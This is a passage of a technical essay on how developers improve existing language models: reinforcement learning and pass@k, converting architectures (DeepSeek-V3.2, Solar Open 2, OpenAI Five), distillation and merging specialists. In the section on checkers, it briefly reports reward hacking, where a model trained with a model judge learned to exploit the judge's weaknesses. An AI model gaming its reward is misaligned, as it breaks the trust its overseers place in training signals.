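*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how well a model does on a single try, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

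An invented example shows why the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 1% of its attempts. After training, the model solves one of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 score has risen from 1% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model's chance of solving each problem is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%,$$

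so it scores about 92% on average, while the trained model scores 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and compared them with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths test. On one test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The team reports the same pattern for coding and for problems that include images.

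As training progressed, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The base model already had a reasonable chance of producing the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not enabled them to produce new ones.

According to Interconnects, developers once tried to teach models maths by fine-tuning them on millions of worked examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gets much better results. A model seems unlikely to have learned that much maths from so few problems, so most of the ability was probably there already. Researchers call this the elicitation view. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues that also suggests the training activates or rearranges existing abilities more than it adds knowledge.

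One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. When the answer is a whole number, a model with 256 tries may get it right through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On that measure, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those without it at every number of attempts.

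Yue and colleagues anticipated that the base model might have guessed some answers, so they read its solutions to some of the hardest questions themselves. On a set of school maths problems, the model had reached the right answer to 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true for five out of six questions, excluding one unclear case. These samples are too small to settle whether guessing explains the maths results. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for the coding results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

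Another reply is that the training in these experiments was too short or too narrow. Liu and colleagues, in a study of prolonged training known as ProRL, argue that the base model matches the trained one only where its pretraining was already strong, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend its reasoning elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that argument but mostly supports the opposite view. It finds that the usual training method mainly preserves the range of problems the base model could solve.

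The worked example of GRPO suggests how both sides could be partly right. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, the chance falls to about 0.16%, and almost every group is useless for training. A standard run therefore improves the model on problems it sometimes solves and does little for those it almost never solves. But practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a harder one from 0.01% to 1%, and the model could then start learning from the harder problem too. Longer training on a wide mix of problems makes this more likely.

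*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range, because the problems that most need new ways of reasoning produce no correct attempts. It argues that training needs some added structure before rewards can help, and that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model practises on as it improves, can take the model past the base model's limit. It also proposes a sensible test of such claims, which is to check whether problems that the base model failed in a large number of attempts become solvable in the same number after training.

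The evidence so far favours the elicitation view for short, standard runs on small open models in well-covered subjects such as maths. We can infer much less from it about the largest companies' current training, which is longer and more varied. Even Yue and colleagues suggest in their abstract that larger-scale training and practice on multi-step tasks might move the limit.

### How firm is the ceiling?

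The quality of the base model matters. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights. Their AIME results did not improve meaningfully, and they started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved a lot.

DeepSeek later ran similar training, for about 10,000 steps each, on two base models from the Qwen family. The 32-billion-weight model ended at 47.0% on AIME 2024 and a 7-billion-weight model specialised in maths at 22.3%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Size can't fully explain these differences, because the small maths model did gain from the training. The version of that model that DeepSeek used for comparison, which had ordinary fine-tuning, scored only 7.9%. What a base model has learned in pretraining seems to matter as well as its size. At the extreme, *The Invisible Leash* considers it unlikely that this training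 could give GPT-2 advanced reasoning.

If the elicitation view is right, reinforcement learning can improve each base model only so far. A developer can make those gains quickly, but further gains require a better base model, which means another long pretraining run. The gains available may still be large. Yue and colleagues compared what trained models achieved in one attempt with what their base models achieved in 256. The gap stayed wide for all six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested, which suggests that a lot of ability was still unused and that switching from one known algorithm to another would recover little of it.

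On an easier test, making a model more reliable can add little to its score. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 90.0% when it had 64 attempts, so getting every problem it sometimes solved right the first time would have added only about ten percentage points.

If prolonged training does add abilities, the base model doesn't set a fixed limit on what further training can achieve. A developer could keep improving the same model for as long as it had suitable problems, reliable ways to check the answers, and spare chips. Progress would gradually slow rather than stop, mainly because each gain would take more compute than the last.

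The difference between the two views also matters less than it seems for long tasks. For forecasting what a company could do with its models, greater reliability can be as important as a new skill. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and the model can't tell when it has made a mistake. If training raises its reliability per step from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. The model can then do a job it almost always failed before, even though the training taught it no new step. A base model that succeeds once in 200 tries is of little use unless somebody can pick out the successful try, and most real work has no automatic checker.

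A better base model can make further gains possible. Interconnects argues that larger base models can absorb more varied improvements, so growth in pretraining also speeds up post-training. Developers can also get past the limit without new pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs could solve problems that their base models could not.

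## Putting a new architecture into a trained model

The improvements described so far don't change the network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. Changing the architecture seems like the clearest reason to pretrain a new model from scratch. Pretraining adjusts billions of weights to work together in one particular architecture, so if a developer replaces a layer, the layers after it receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

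Developers have changed the architecture of trained models with little or no loss of quality. This works best when the altered network can start by computing almost the same thing as the old one. If it can't, the developer has to discard old weights, and the further training can amount to a full pretraining run.

### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek built V3.2 from a checkpoint of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the only architectural change was to attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

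Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it. A text of $L$ tokens needs about $L^2/2$ comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. At V3.2's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, that is 8.6 billion pairs of tokens in every layer. With sparse attention, each token draws on at most 2,048 earlier tokens, which leaves about 0.27 billion pairs, or 32 times fewer.

A small added network, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, chooses the 2,048 tokens. It gives each earlier token $s$ a score for its relevance to the current token $t$:

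$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j} \cdot \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s).$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are short lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and their product is large when they match well. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The indexer makes several comparisons, numbered $j$, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ set how much each one counts. The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens, but it is small and uses low-precision arithmetic, so each score takes far less computation than a full attention calculation.

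A new indexer starts with random weights, so it would choose tokens more or less at random and ruin the model's output. DeepSeek avoided this by training in two stages.

1. **Warm-up.** DeepSeek kept ordinary attention switched on and froze every weight outside the indexer. It then trained the indexer to predict how strongly the existing attention layers weighted each earlier token. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
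2. **Sparse training.** DeepSeek switched to sparse attention and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned to predict text from the selected tokens, while the indexer continued to learn from the main model's attention.

V3.1-Terminus descends from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The two stages of the conversion together used about 6.4% as many tokens, and the warm-up alone used about 0.014%. At the pace of V3's 54-day pretraining, the whole conversion would have taken about three and a half days. The actual time may have differed because the conversion used much longer texts and a different kind of attention.

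DeepSeek then had to repeat post-training on the converted base model. The reinforcement learning for the final V3.2 cost over 10% as much as pretraining, which was probably more than the change of architecture cost. A developer that changes the base model several times may have to repeat some of this work each time.

### Similar quality at a lower running cost

In September 2025, DeepSeek released an experimental version, V3.2-Exp, with the same architecture as the final model. DeepSeek used the same post-training method for it as for V3.1-Terminus, so comparing the two is a good test of the new attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that they performed similarly on standard benchmarks, for both short and long texts. Their scores were also close when people chose between anonymous answers. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on one independent test of long documents, and did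 better on several measures in a test about long stories.

These results are good evidence that the conversion did little damage, but they don't show a general rise in ability. The main gain was lower running costs. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, it cut what it charges other companies to run its models by more than 50%. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so the cut is only a rough guide to the saving. The saving on a whole answer should be well below 32-fold because the indexer and the rest of the network still have to run, and it is much smaller for short texts.

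The developer also needs software that can run the new design. To support V3.2-Exp, SGLang (2025), which makes open-source software for running language models, had to add a new attention system and extra storage for the indexer. It also had to handle one component that processed tokens in blocks of 64 and another that processed them one at a time. SGLang had a working version on the day the model came out. This work requires skilled engineers but no additional data centre.

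A model that needs less compute to run frees chips for other work, as a more efficient harness does. It also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the amount of compute ordinary attention uses on long texts is an obstacle to both post-training and serving customers.

Reducing the compute needed to process long texts also makes longer reasoning more practical. DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty on long answers. On a February 2025 maths competition, Speciale solved 99.2% of problems with about 27,000 tokens per answer, while the standard V3.2 solved 92.5% with about 19,000. Speciale also scored higher on programming contests, with a rating of 2701 against 2386, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Some of the gain may have come from Speciale's training data, which contained only reasoning problems, including extra material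 on mathematical proofs.

Sparse attention did not give V3.2 the knowledge that a larger pretraining run might have. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says the model still knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute. DeepSeek planned to close this gap with more pretraining.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more weights without a matching rise in computation per token.

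Upcycling turns a trained dense model into a mixture of experts. In the simplest version, the developer copies each feed-forward layer (the layer that processes each token separately, after attention) several times and adds a router that chooses which copies process each token. The copies start out identical, so the new model can at first behave like the old one almost regardless of which copies the router chooses. With further training, the copies receive different tokens and begin to specialise.

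*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this on Nemotron 2B, a dense model with about two billion weights. The researchers gave the original and an upcycled version the same further training on 100 billion tokens. The dense model soon stopped improving much, while the upcycled one kept getting better and finished with a 1.1% lower loss (the average error in predicting the next token). The extra weights therefore let the model learn from data that the dense version could no longer make much use of.

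For a large budget, it is fairer to compare upcycling with training a mixture of experts from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) fitted equations to many training runs to compare the two. Upcycling is more efficient up to a threshold number of additional training tokens, which depends on the starting model, and training from scratch is more efficient beyond it.

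The threshold depends on the model. Upcycling gives less of an advantage when the dense model is larger or was trained on more tokens before the conversion. Both findings apply to leading developers, whose models are large and extensively trained. They can still upcycle a model when they have little compute to spare, but the old weights help less as the compute budget for the new model grows.

### Converting attention to linear attention

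Sparse attention still stores information about every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token. Memory use stays constant, but the summary can lose details that ordinary attention would retrieve. Many recent designs therefore use ordinary attention in perhaps a quarter of the layers and linear attention in the rest.

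A developer can convert a finished model by training each linear layer to imitate the attention layer it replaces. Both layers receive the same input, and training reduces the squared difference between their outputs. The developer then trains the assembled model so that the remaining errors don't build up from layer to layer. *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that applied this approach to language models with 7 to 72 billion weights without much effect on performance.

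In their own experiments, they made more drastic changes. In one, they replaced the layers that detect local patterns in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with simpler layers that have no built-in information about where things are in a picture. They replaced one layer at a time and trained the new layers to match the original's internal activity. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.1%. When they replaced all of these layers at once and trained the network for the same number of steps without the matching, accuracy reached only 40.0%.

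The gradual method clearly helped, but much of the benefit in these experiments seems to have come from the old network's structure rather than from what it had learned. Subramaniam and colleagues got comparable results when they used an untrained ResNet-18 as the model to imitate, which suggests that the structure itself made the new network easier to train. That is useful for designing networks, but it is weak evidence that a developer can move years of accumulated training into any new architecture.

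The point at which training from scratch overtakes conversion is less clear for linear attention than for upcycling, though large developers' choices offer a hint. The Korean company Upstage says in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that every recent large model it knows of that mixes linear and ordinary attention was pretrained from scratch.

One reason may be that a new architecture can help a model learn faster as well as make it cheaper to run. Upstage compared its new design, which has linear attention in three-quarters of its layers, with its previous one by training small models of each kind from scratch. The new design needed 210 billion tokens of training to reach 55% on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, and the old one needed 671 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the new design needed 210 billion and the old one 377 billion. A developer that converts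 a finished model has already done the pretraining with the slower design, so the conversion lowers its running cost but speeds up learning only in whatever training remains.

### Solar Open 2 kept 2.3%

Upstage's Solar Open 2 shows that a developer who changes several parts of a model's design at once may be able to reuse few of the old weights. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights, compared with 102 billion in Solar Open 1. Upstage changed 36 of the 48 attention layers to linear attention, removed the old method of marking each token's position, and raised the number of experts per layer from 128 to 320. It copied only the weights that still fitted the new design.

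| Part of Solar Open 2 | Weights | Starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Token representations and output layer | 1.61 billion | copied |
| Main parts of the 12 ordinary attention layers | 0.91 billion | copied |
| Parts of the 36 linear attention layers with a matching shape | 2.42 billion | copied from the old attention layers |
| Other parts of the linear attention layers | about 2.5 billion | random |
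| The expert that every token passes through | 0.75 billion | copied |
| The other 320 experts in each layer, with their routers | about 241.7 billion | random |

The 5.69 billion copied weights make up 2.3% of the new model. They were only 5.6% of Solar Open 1, so Upstage discarded nearly all of the old model's trained weights. It could have filled the new model with duplicates of the old experts, as in upcycling, but was concerned that the duplicates would stay too similar and fail to specialise.

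To measure the benefit, Upstage trained two versions of a 200-billion-weight test model with the same architecture, data and training settings but different starting weights. The version that started with the 5.69 billion copied weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the version that started with only random weights needed 21.5 billion, about 1.7 times as many.

Upstage then trained the full model on about 12 trillion tokens. Even the slower test run reached a loss of 1.8 within the first 0.2% of that, so the comparison covers only the beginning of training.

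How much training the copied weights saved over the full run depends on how the lead developed. If it stayed at 8.9 billion tokens, Upstage saved less than 0.1% of the run, but if the ratio of 1.7 held, a model with random starting weights would have needed about 20 trillion tokens to match the final one. The ratio rose during the test, from about 1.15 at a loss of 2.6 to 1.7 at a loss of 1.8, so the lead wasn't shrinking yet.

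Still, there are good reasons to expect the head start to fade. The copied parts include the representations of individual tokens and other general machinery, and a model with random weights also learns the basics of these early in training. After that, both models have to train the same 242 billion expert weights from scratch, and the copied parts help little with that. Copying could therefore halve the time it takes to learn common words but save a smaller share of the time it takes to learn organic chemistry.

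Upstage trained Solar Open 2 on 12 trillion tokens, so it counts as a new model when judging how quickly developers can improve existing ones, even though Upstage calls its method a partial warm start. DeepSeek's conversion used about a thirteenth as many tokens because it kept all the old weights and added one small component.

### OpenAI Five's surgery

The most thorough test of inherited weights came before large language models. Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system learned by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept changing the network during training.

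The game's publisher released new versions with different rules, and the researchers kept finding information or actions they wanted to add. Starting again every time would have been far too slow and expensive, so they developed methods, which they called surgery, for altering the network while keeping its level of skill. They made more than 20 major changes in ten months, or about one every two weeks, and the network grew from 43 million to 159 million weights.

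Widening a layer shows the basic idea. Suppose one layer turns an input $x$ into $y = W_1x + B_1$, and the next turns $y$ into $z = W_2y + B_2$. To add units to the first layer, the researchers set

$$\hat{W}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{B}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ R' \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W}_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are random numbers. The new units produce random values, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so $z$ is exactly what it was before. Further training can then move the zeros to other values if the new units turn out to be useful. The random numbers matter because units with identical weights would all learn the same thing.

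Other changes needed more care. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory, zeros wouldn't work because the new and old units fed into each other at every step. The researchers instead used random values small enough not to harm the system's play. They also introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of the practice games. When they once introduced a new action all at once, the system used it badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of that mistake.

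Surgery let OpenAI meet tight deadlines. The company moved the system to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions, OG, and won 2–0.

### The Rerun

After the match, the researchers trained a second system, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final version of the game and the final network design from the start. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with about 770 for the original. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second.) Rerun nevertheless won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped.

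So a fresh start took about a fifth of the compute and gave a much stronger player. But OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have done better by starting fresh every time, because Rerun benefited from ten months of work on the code, the game interface and the training settings. Much of the original's compute had gone on finding out what those should be. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting fresh for each change, with 20 training runs of two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each run had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times as much as the original. Both figures are too high as forecasts, because the researchers would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a new run.

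The compute figures also cover only the chips that updated the weights, which were about 30% of the cost, and leave out those that ran the practice games. The original system's total omits any training before the team last started again. The gap in skill is harder to dismiss. Berner and colleagues concluded that the system with surgery had levelled off at a lower standard than the one trained from scratch, and left how to avoid this to future research.

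Some of the old system's flaws came from its history. Surgery could add parts without changing the output but usually couldn't remove them, so the network kept inputs that the team no longer used and had fixed at constant values. A researcher investigating a failed surgery found 128 leftover weights from an abandoned experiment. Setting them all to zero made the system win about 55% of games against its unmodified self, while random changes to the same weights always made it worse. Months of training had not produced this simple improvement, perhaps because it raised the win rate but hardly changed the score that the system was learning to maximise.

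A model's training history could also help. Rerun had every item in the game available from the start. One of them, a powerful sword that enemies can pick up if its owner dies, sent Rerun into a downward spiral. The original system encountered the sword only after months of training and had no such problem. The researchers suspect this was because it had already learned to play for the good of the team.

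### What inherited weights cost

OpenAI found the gap in skill only because it also trained a model from scratch. Comparing a converted model with its predecessor, as DeepSeek did, can show that the conversion did no harm, but not how good the model would have been if it had used the new architecture from the start of training on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3.2 may therefore be less capable than a model trained that way, and its benchmark results wouldn't reveal the difference.

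*Q-First* (Fan, 2026), a small experiment with language models, did make both comparisons. It tested a change to the order of calculations in each layer, meant to let two devices work at the same time instead of one after the other, although Fan did not measure any increase in speed. In small models trained from scratch, the new order made no difference to the loss beyond random variation.

Converting a finished model made it worse, and retraining did not fully repair it. Fan rewired Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, which immediately raised its loss by 0.0746 bits per byte of text. Retraining about 9.5% of the weights removed most of this increase, but the loss was still 0.0142 higher than that of an unconverted model given the same extra training. For a model with 4 billion weights, the remaining gap was 0.0088. In a related design, moving the affected step further from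 its original place increased the gap from 0.0123 to 0.0556.

Fan treats the remaining loss as an upper limit, because the converted model had to use part of its training to repair the damage. Training more of the weights reduced the loss a little further, to 0.0114 on the smaller model. The models trained from scratch were also far from fully trained, so a difference might have appeared later. But the results fit the other evidence that inherited weights are most useful when the new network does nearly the same calculation as the old one.

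Small losses could matter to a developer that makes many changes in a row. If ten conversions each left a loss of 0.014 bits per byte and the losses added up, the total would be about twice the damage that Fan's rewiring did before any repair. The total might be smaller, because each round of training could also repair losses from earlier rounds. OpenAI Five improved through more than 20 operations but still fell well short of Rerun.

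A developer in a hurry may accept that. It can test a new design on its best existing model within days and save on running costs, then pretrain from scratch once the design has settled. Pretraining would still take months, but the developer would do it once instead of after every change.

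## Training models on the outputs of other models

A model usually does better when it can think for longer or make many attempts, but this uses more chip time on every question. Developers can instead spend that chip time during training. They let a model work on problems at length, select its best answers, and train a model to produce similar answers directly. They can then repeat the process with the improved model on harder problems.

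The idea is older than chatbots. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a slow search to find better moves than its neural network chose alone, then trained the network to predict those moves. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the program reached superhuman play without studying human games. Other researchers described the same method that year under the name "expert iteration".

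### From a large model to a small one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek did this with R1, fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared while building R1. It gave these students no reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the Qwen student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1 and only 47.0% for a Qwen model of the student's size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead.

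Distillation can also greatly reduce the compute needed to train a new model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the newsletter essay behind the estimate of 10 times a year, gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's early language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. That reduction of more than 30-fold excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

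### A model's own best answers

A developer that can check answers doesn't need a stronger teacher. In self-training, the model attempts each problem many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 tries is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%.$$

The developer therefore gets a correct solution to train on for nearly every problem of that difficulty, even though the model usually fails on its first try. Self-training only copies the correct solutions, while GRPO uses the same kind of attempts but also makes the wrong answers less likely.

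Epoch AI's 2023 study includes an example of self-training in which a model trained on coding puzzles it had written, with a compute-equivalent gain of over 22. A computer ran the model's solutions to see which worked. The test also consisted of programming puzzles, so the figure doesn't measure how much the method would help with other tasks.

### Merging specialists

Training in one subject can undo progress in another. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model on instruction following, then maths, then software engineering, and its maths got worse during the last stage. A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy of the same checkpoint in each subject, then merging the copies into one model.

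Upstage trained twelve specialist models for Solar Open 2, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. Three covered maths, science and code, and five covered tool use, such as searching the web or handling office files. The other four covered following instructions, human preferences, safety, and knowing when not to answer.

The simplest way to merge the twelve specialists would be to fine-tune one model to copy answers from all of them. But a model trained only on fixed answers isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error that the relevant specialist wouldn't have made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further errors more likely.

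Upstage used on-policy distillation instead, in which the student learns from answers it writes itself.

1. The student answers a question.
2. The specialist in that subject reads the answer and, at each token, calculates how likely it would have been to write every possible next token.
3. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

At each token, the algorithm tries to reduce

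$$D = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the student's probability of writing token $v$ next and $q(v)$ is the specialist's. If the two agree, $D$ is zero. If there are two plausible tokens, and the student gives each a 50% chance while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, $D$ is about 0.51.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, but this method gives the student a separate correction for each token. It also doesn't need to compare a group of answers, so Upstage generated only one per question. Groups of 16, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, would have required 16 times as many answers. The specialists were too large to keep on the chips all at once, so Upstage loaded one at a time and grouped the questions by subject to swap them less often.

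Upstage doesn't report how the merged model compares with its specialists, but other developers do. Ma and colleagues found that on-policy distillation preserved about 94% of the specialists' gains, while fine-tuning on the specialists' fixed answers preserved 82%. Xiaomi also used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 67.8% of tasks, the specialist 74.2% and the merged model 73.4%.

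The specialists in the 30-billion-weight experiment had probably changed little from the checkpoint they shared with the student, because they had since gone through only reinforcement learning. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists that had also gone through large-scale fine-tuning and had changed more from their starting point. The table shows how much of the specialists' gain each method preserved.

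| Method | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the models' weights | 33% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers | 82% | 11% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 94% | 30% |
| Improved on-policy distillation | not tested | 97% |

The lower results for the first three methods fit the idea that distant specialists are harder to merge, although the two teams used different models and calculated their averages slightly differently. Plain on-policy distillation made the student worse at business tasks involving tools than before.

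Liang and colleagues traced part of the problem to answer length. Averaging the corrections over all tokens gives more weight to subjects with longer answers. General reasoning answers were about five times as long as answers about images and video, so each reasoning question had about five times as much influence. *Open-MOPD* (2026) reports the same imbalance.

The student and the specialists also tended to favour different next tokens, which made the corrections hard to use. Averaging their weights produced a poor final model but a better starting point for distillation. Liang and colleagues then chose questions that a specialist could answer but the original student could not. They counted every subject equally and used a frozen copy of the starting model to limit unwanted changes.

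The 97% is a share of a small gain, from an average score of 70.1 for the original student to 73.7 for the specialists. The merged model scored 73.6, and many of the tests were internal to the company. Upstage's specialists had also gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 94% from the easier experiment may be too optimistic for Solar Open 2.

Developers can also reuse old checkpoints to speed up later training. In *Mashup Learning*, Lo Cicero Vaina, Chumachenko and Ryabinin (2026) averaged the weights of relevant fine-tuned models and started training on a new task from that average. The new models matched ordinary fine-tuning in 41–46% fewer steps, though the experiments used small models with at most 7 billion weights.

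Specialists suit a developer with a fixed stock of chips partly because they can train at the same time. A single reinforcement-learning run is hard to spread across a whole cluster, but a dozen separate runs can fill it, and a failure in one subject doesn't delay the others. Merging the specialists then adds a fairly short run, for which Liang and colleagues used about 45,000 new questions, plus repeats of those the student had got wrong.

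Large developers now use this method widely. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models built with it, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers.

### Where the loop stops

Self-training depends on how well the developer can check answers. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, about 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If it solves the problem in only 1% of attempts, about 17% are correct, so training on them would mostly teach the model mistakes. An imperfect checker is therefore most harmful on hard problems, where the developer most needs new solutions.

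Tests can catch most errors in a short program, but no program can reliably check whether a research plan is good. For office work, Upstage combined mechanical checks with a language model's judgement. Using a model as a judge lets a developer train on more kinds of tasks, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as happened when DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful.

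Training repeatedly on unselected output can make a model worse. Rare information may disappear by chance, because each generation learns from only a sample of the previous generation's text. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it entirely:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If a sample of a model's outputs omits a fact, a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on to the next generation, but common mistakes enter the training data repeatedly. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

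Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human-written text in the training data and filtering the model-written text. Synthetic data made up about 60% of Upstage's pretraining mix for Solar Open 2, which suggests that a large share of it doesn't necessarily ruin a model.

Distillation also tends to keep the student near its teacher's level. $D$ is lowest when the two models agree, so the training doesn't reward the student for doing better than the teacher. Upstage only wanted Solar Open 2 to match its specialists, so it didn't add a reward for correct answers, which would have given the model more room to surpass them. Still, MiMo-V2-Flash beat its specialists on five of seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

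To go much further, the developer needs a new source of better answers, such as longer thinking or more reinforcement learning. It can train new specialists from the merged model, then merge those too. Ma and colleagues report benefits from repeated rounds, but each round still needs suitable problems and reliable checks.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

With distillation, matching an existing model takes much less compute than building a better one. Catch-up progress is how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches that level. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the highest level of ability developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

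In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives a high estimate of catch-up progress. The paper covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

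The median rate was 16 times a year. The author also weighted each score level by how much they judged it should count, which gave an average of about 60. Their overall estimate for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, from an earlier study that measured pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a method similar to MIRI's and got factors of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but describes that method as unreliable. Its main method gave a factor of about 5 per year with distilled models included.

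One critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove MIRI's result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute, perhaps to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute about a week later, which is too soon for methods to have improved that much.

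The author repeated the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16, while the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause. But the critic still thought the method unreliable because the rates varied so much. In the main analysis, they ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, depending on the score level. Epoch AI raises a similar concern about such estimates, which often fit each line to only a handful of models.

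MIRI's method also counts training compute but not the compute needed to answer questions. In a check of the result against two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart, the later model used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the benchmark. Part of the compute apparently saved in training was therefore used to answer questions instead.

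An estimate of catch-up progress, even if correct, is weak evidence of fast progress at the frontier. DistilBERT needed about 3% of BERT's training compute, but it did not improve on the best available model. A developer that is catching up can train on the leader's outputs, knows that the goal is achievable, and may know which methods worked, while the leader has no stronger model to copy. If catch-up progress were 16-fold a year and imitation accounted for a factor of 8, only a factor of 2 would be left for methods that could also help the leader.

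Nobody knows how much of the improvement in AI models comes from distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found overlapping rates of improvement with and without distilled models, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so researchers can't separate the two groups cleanly. OpenAI, for example, may have trained o3 partly on GPT-4.5's outputs.

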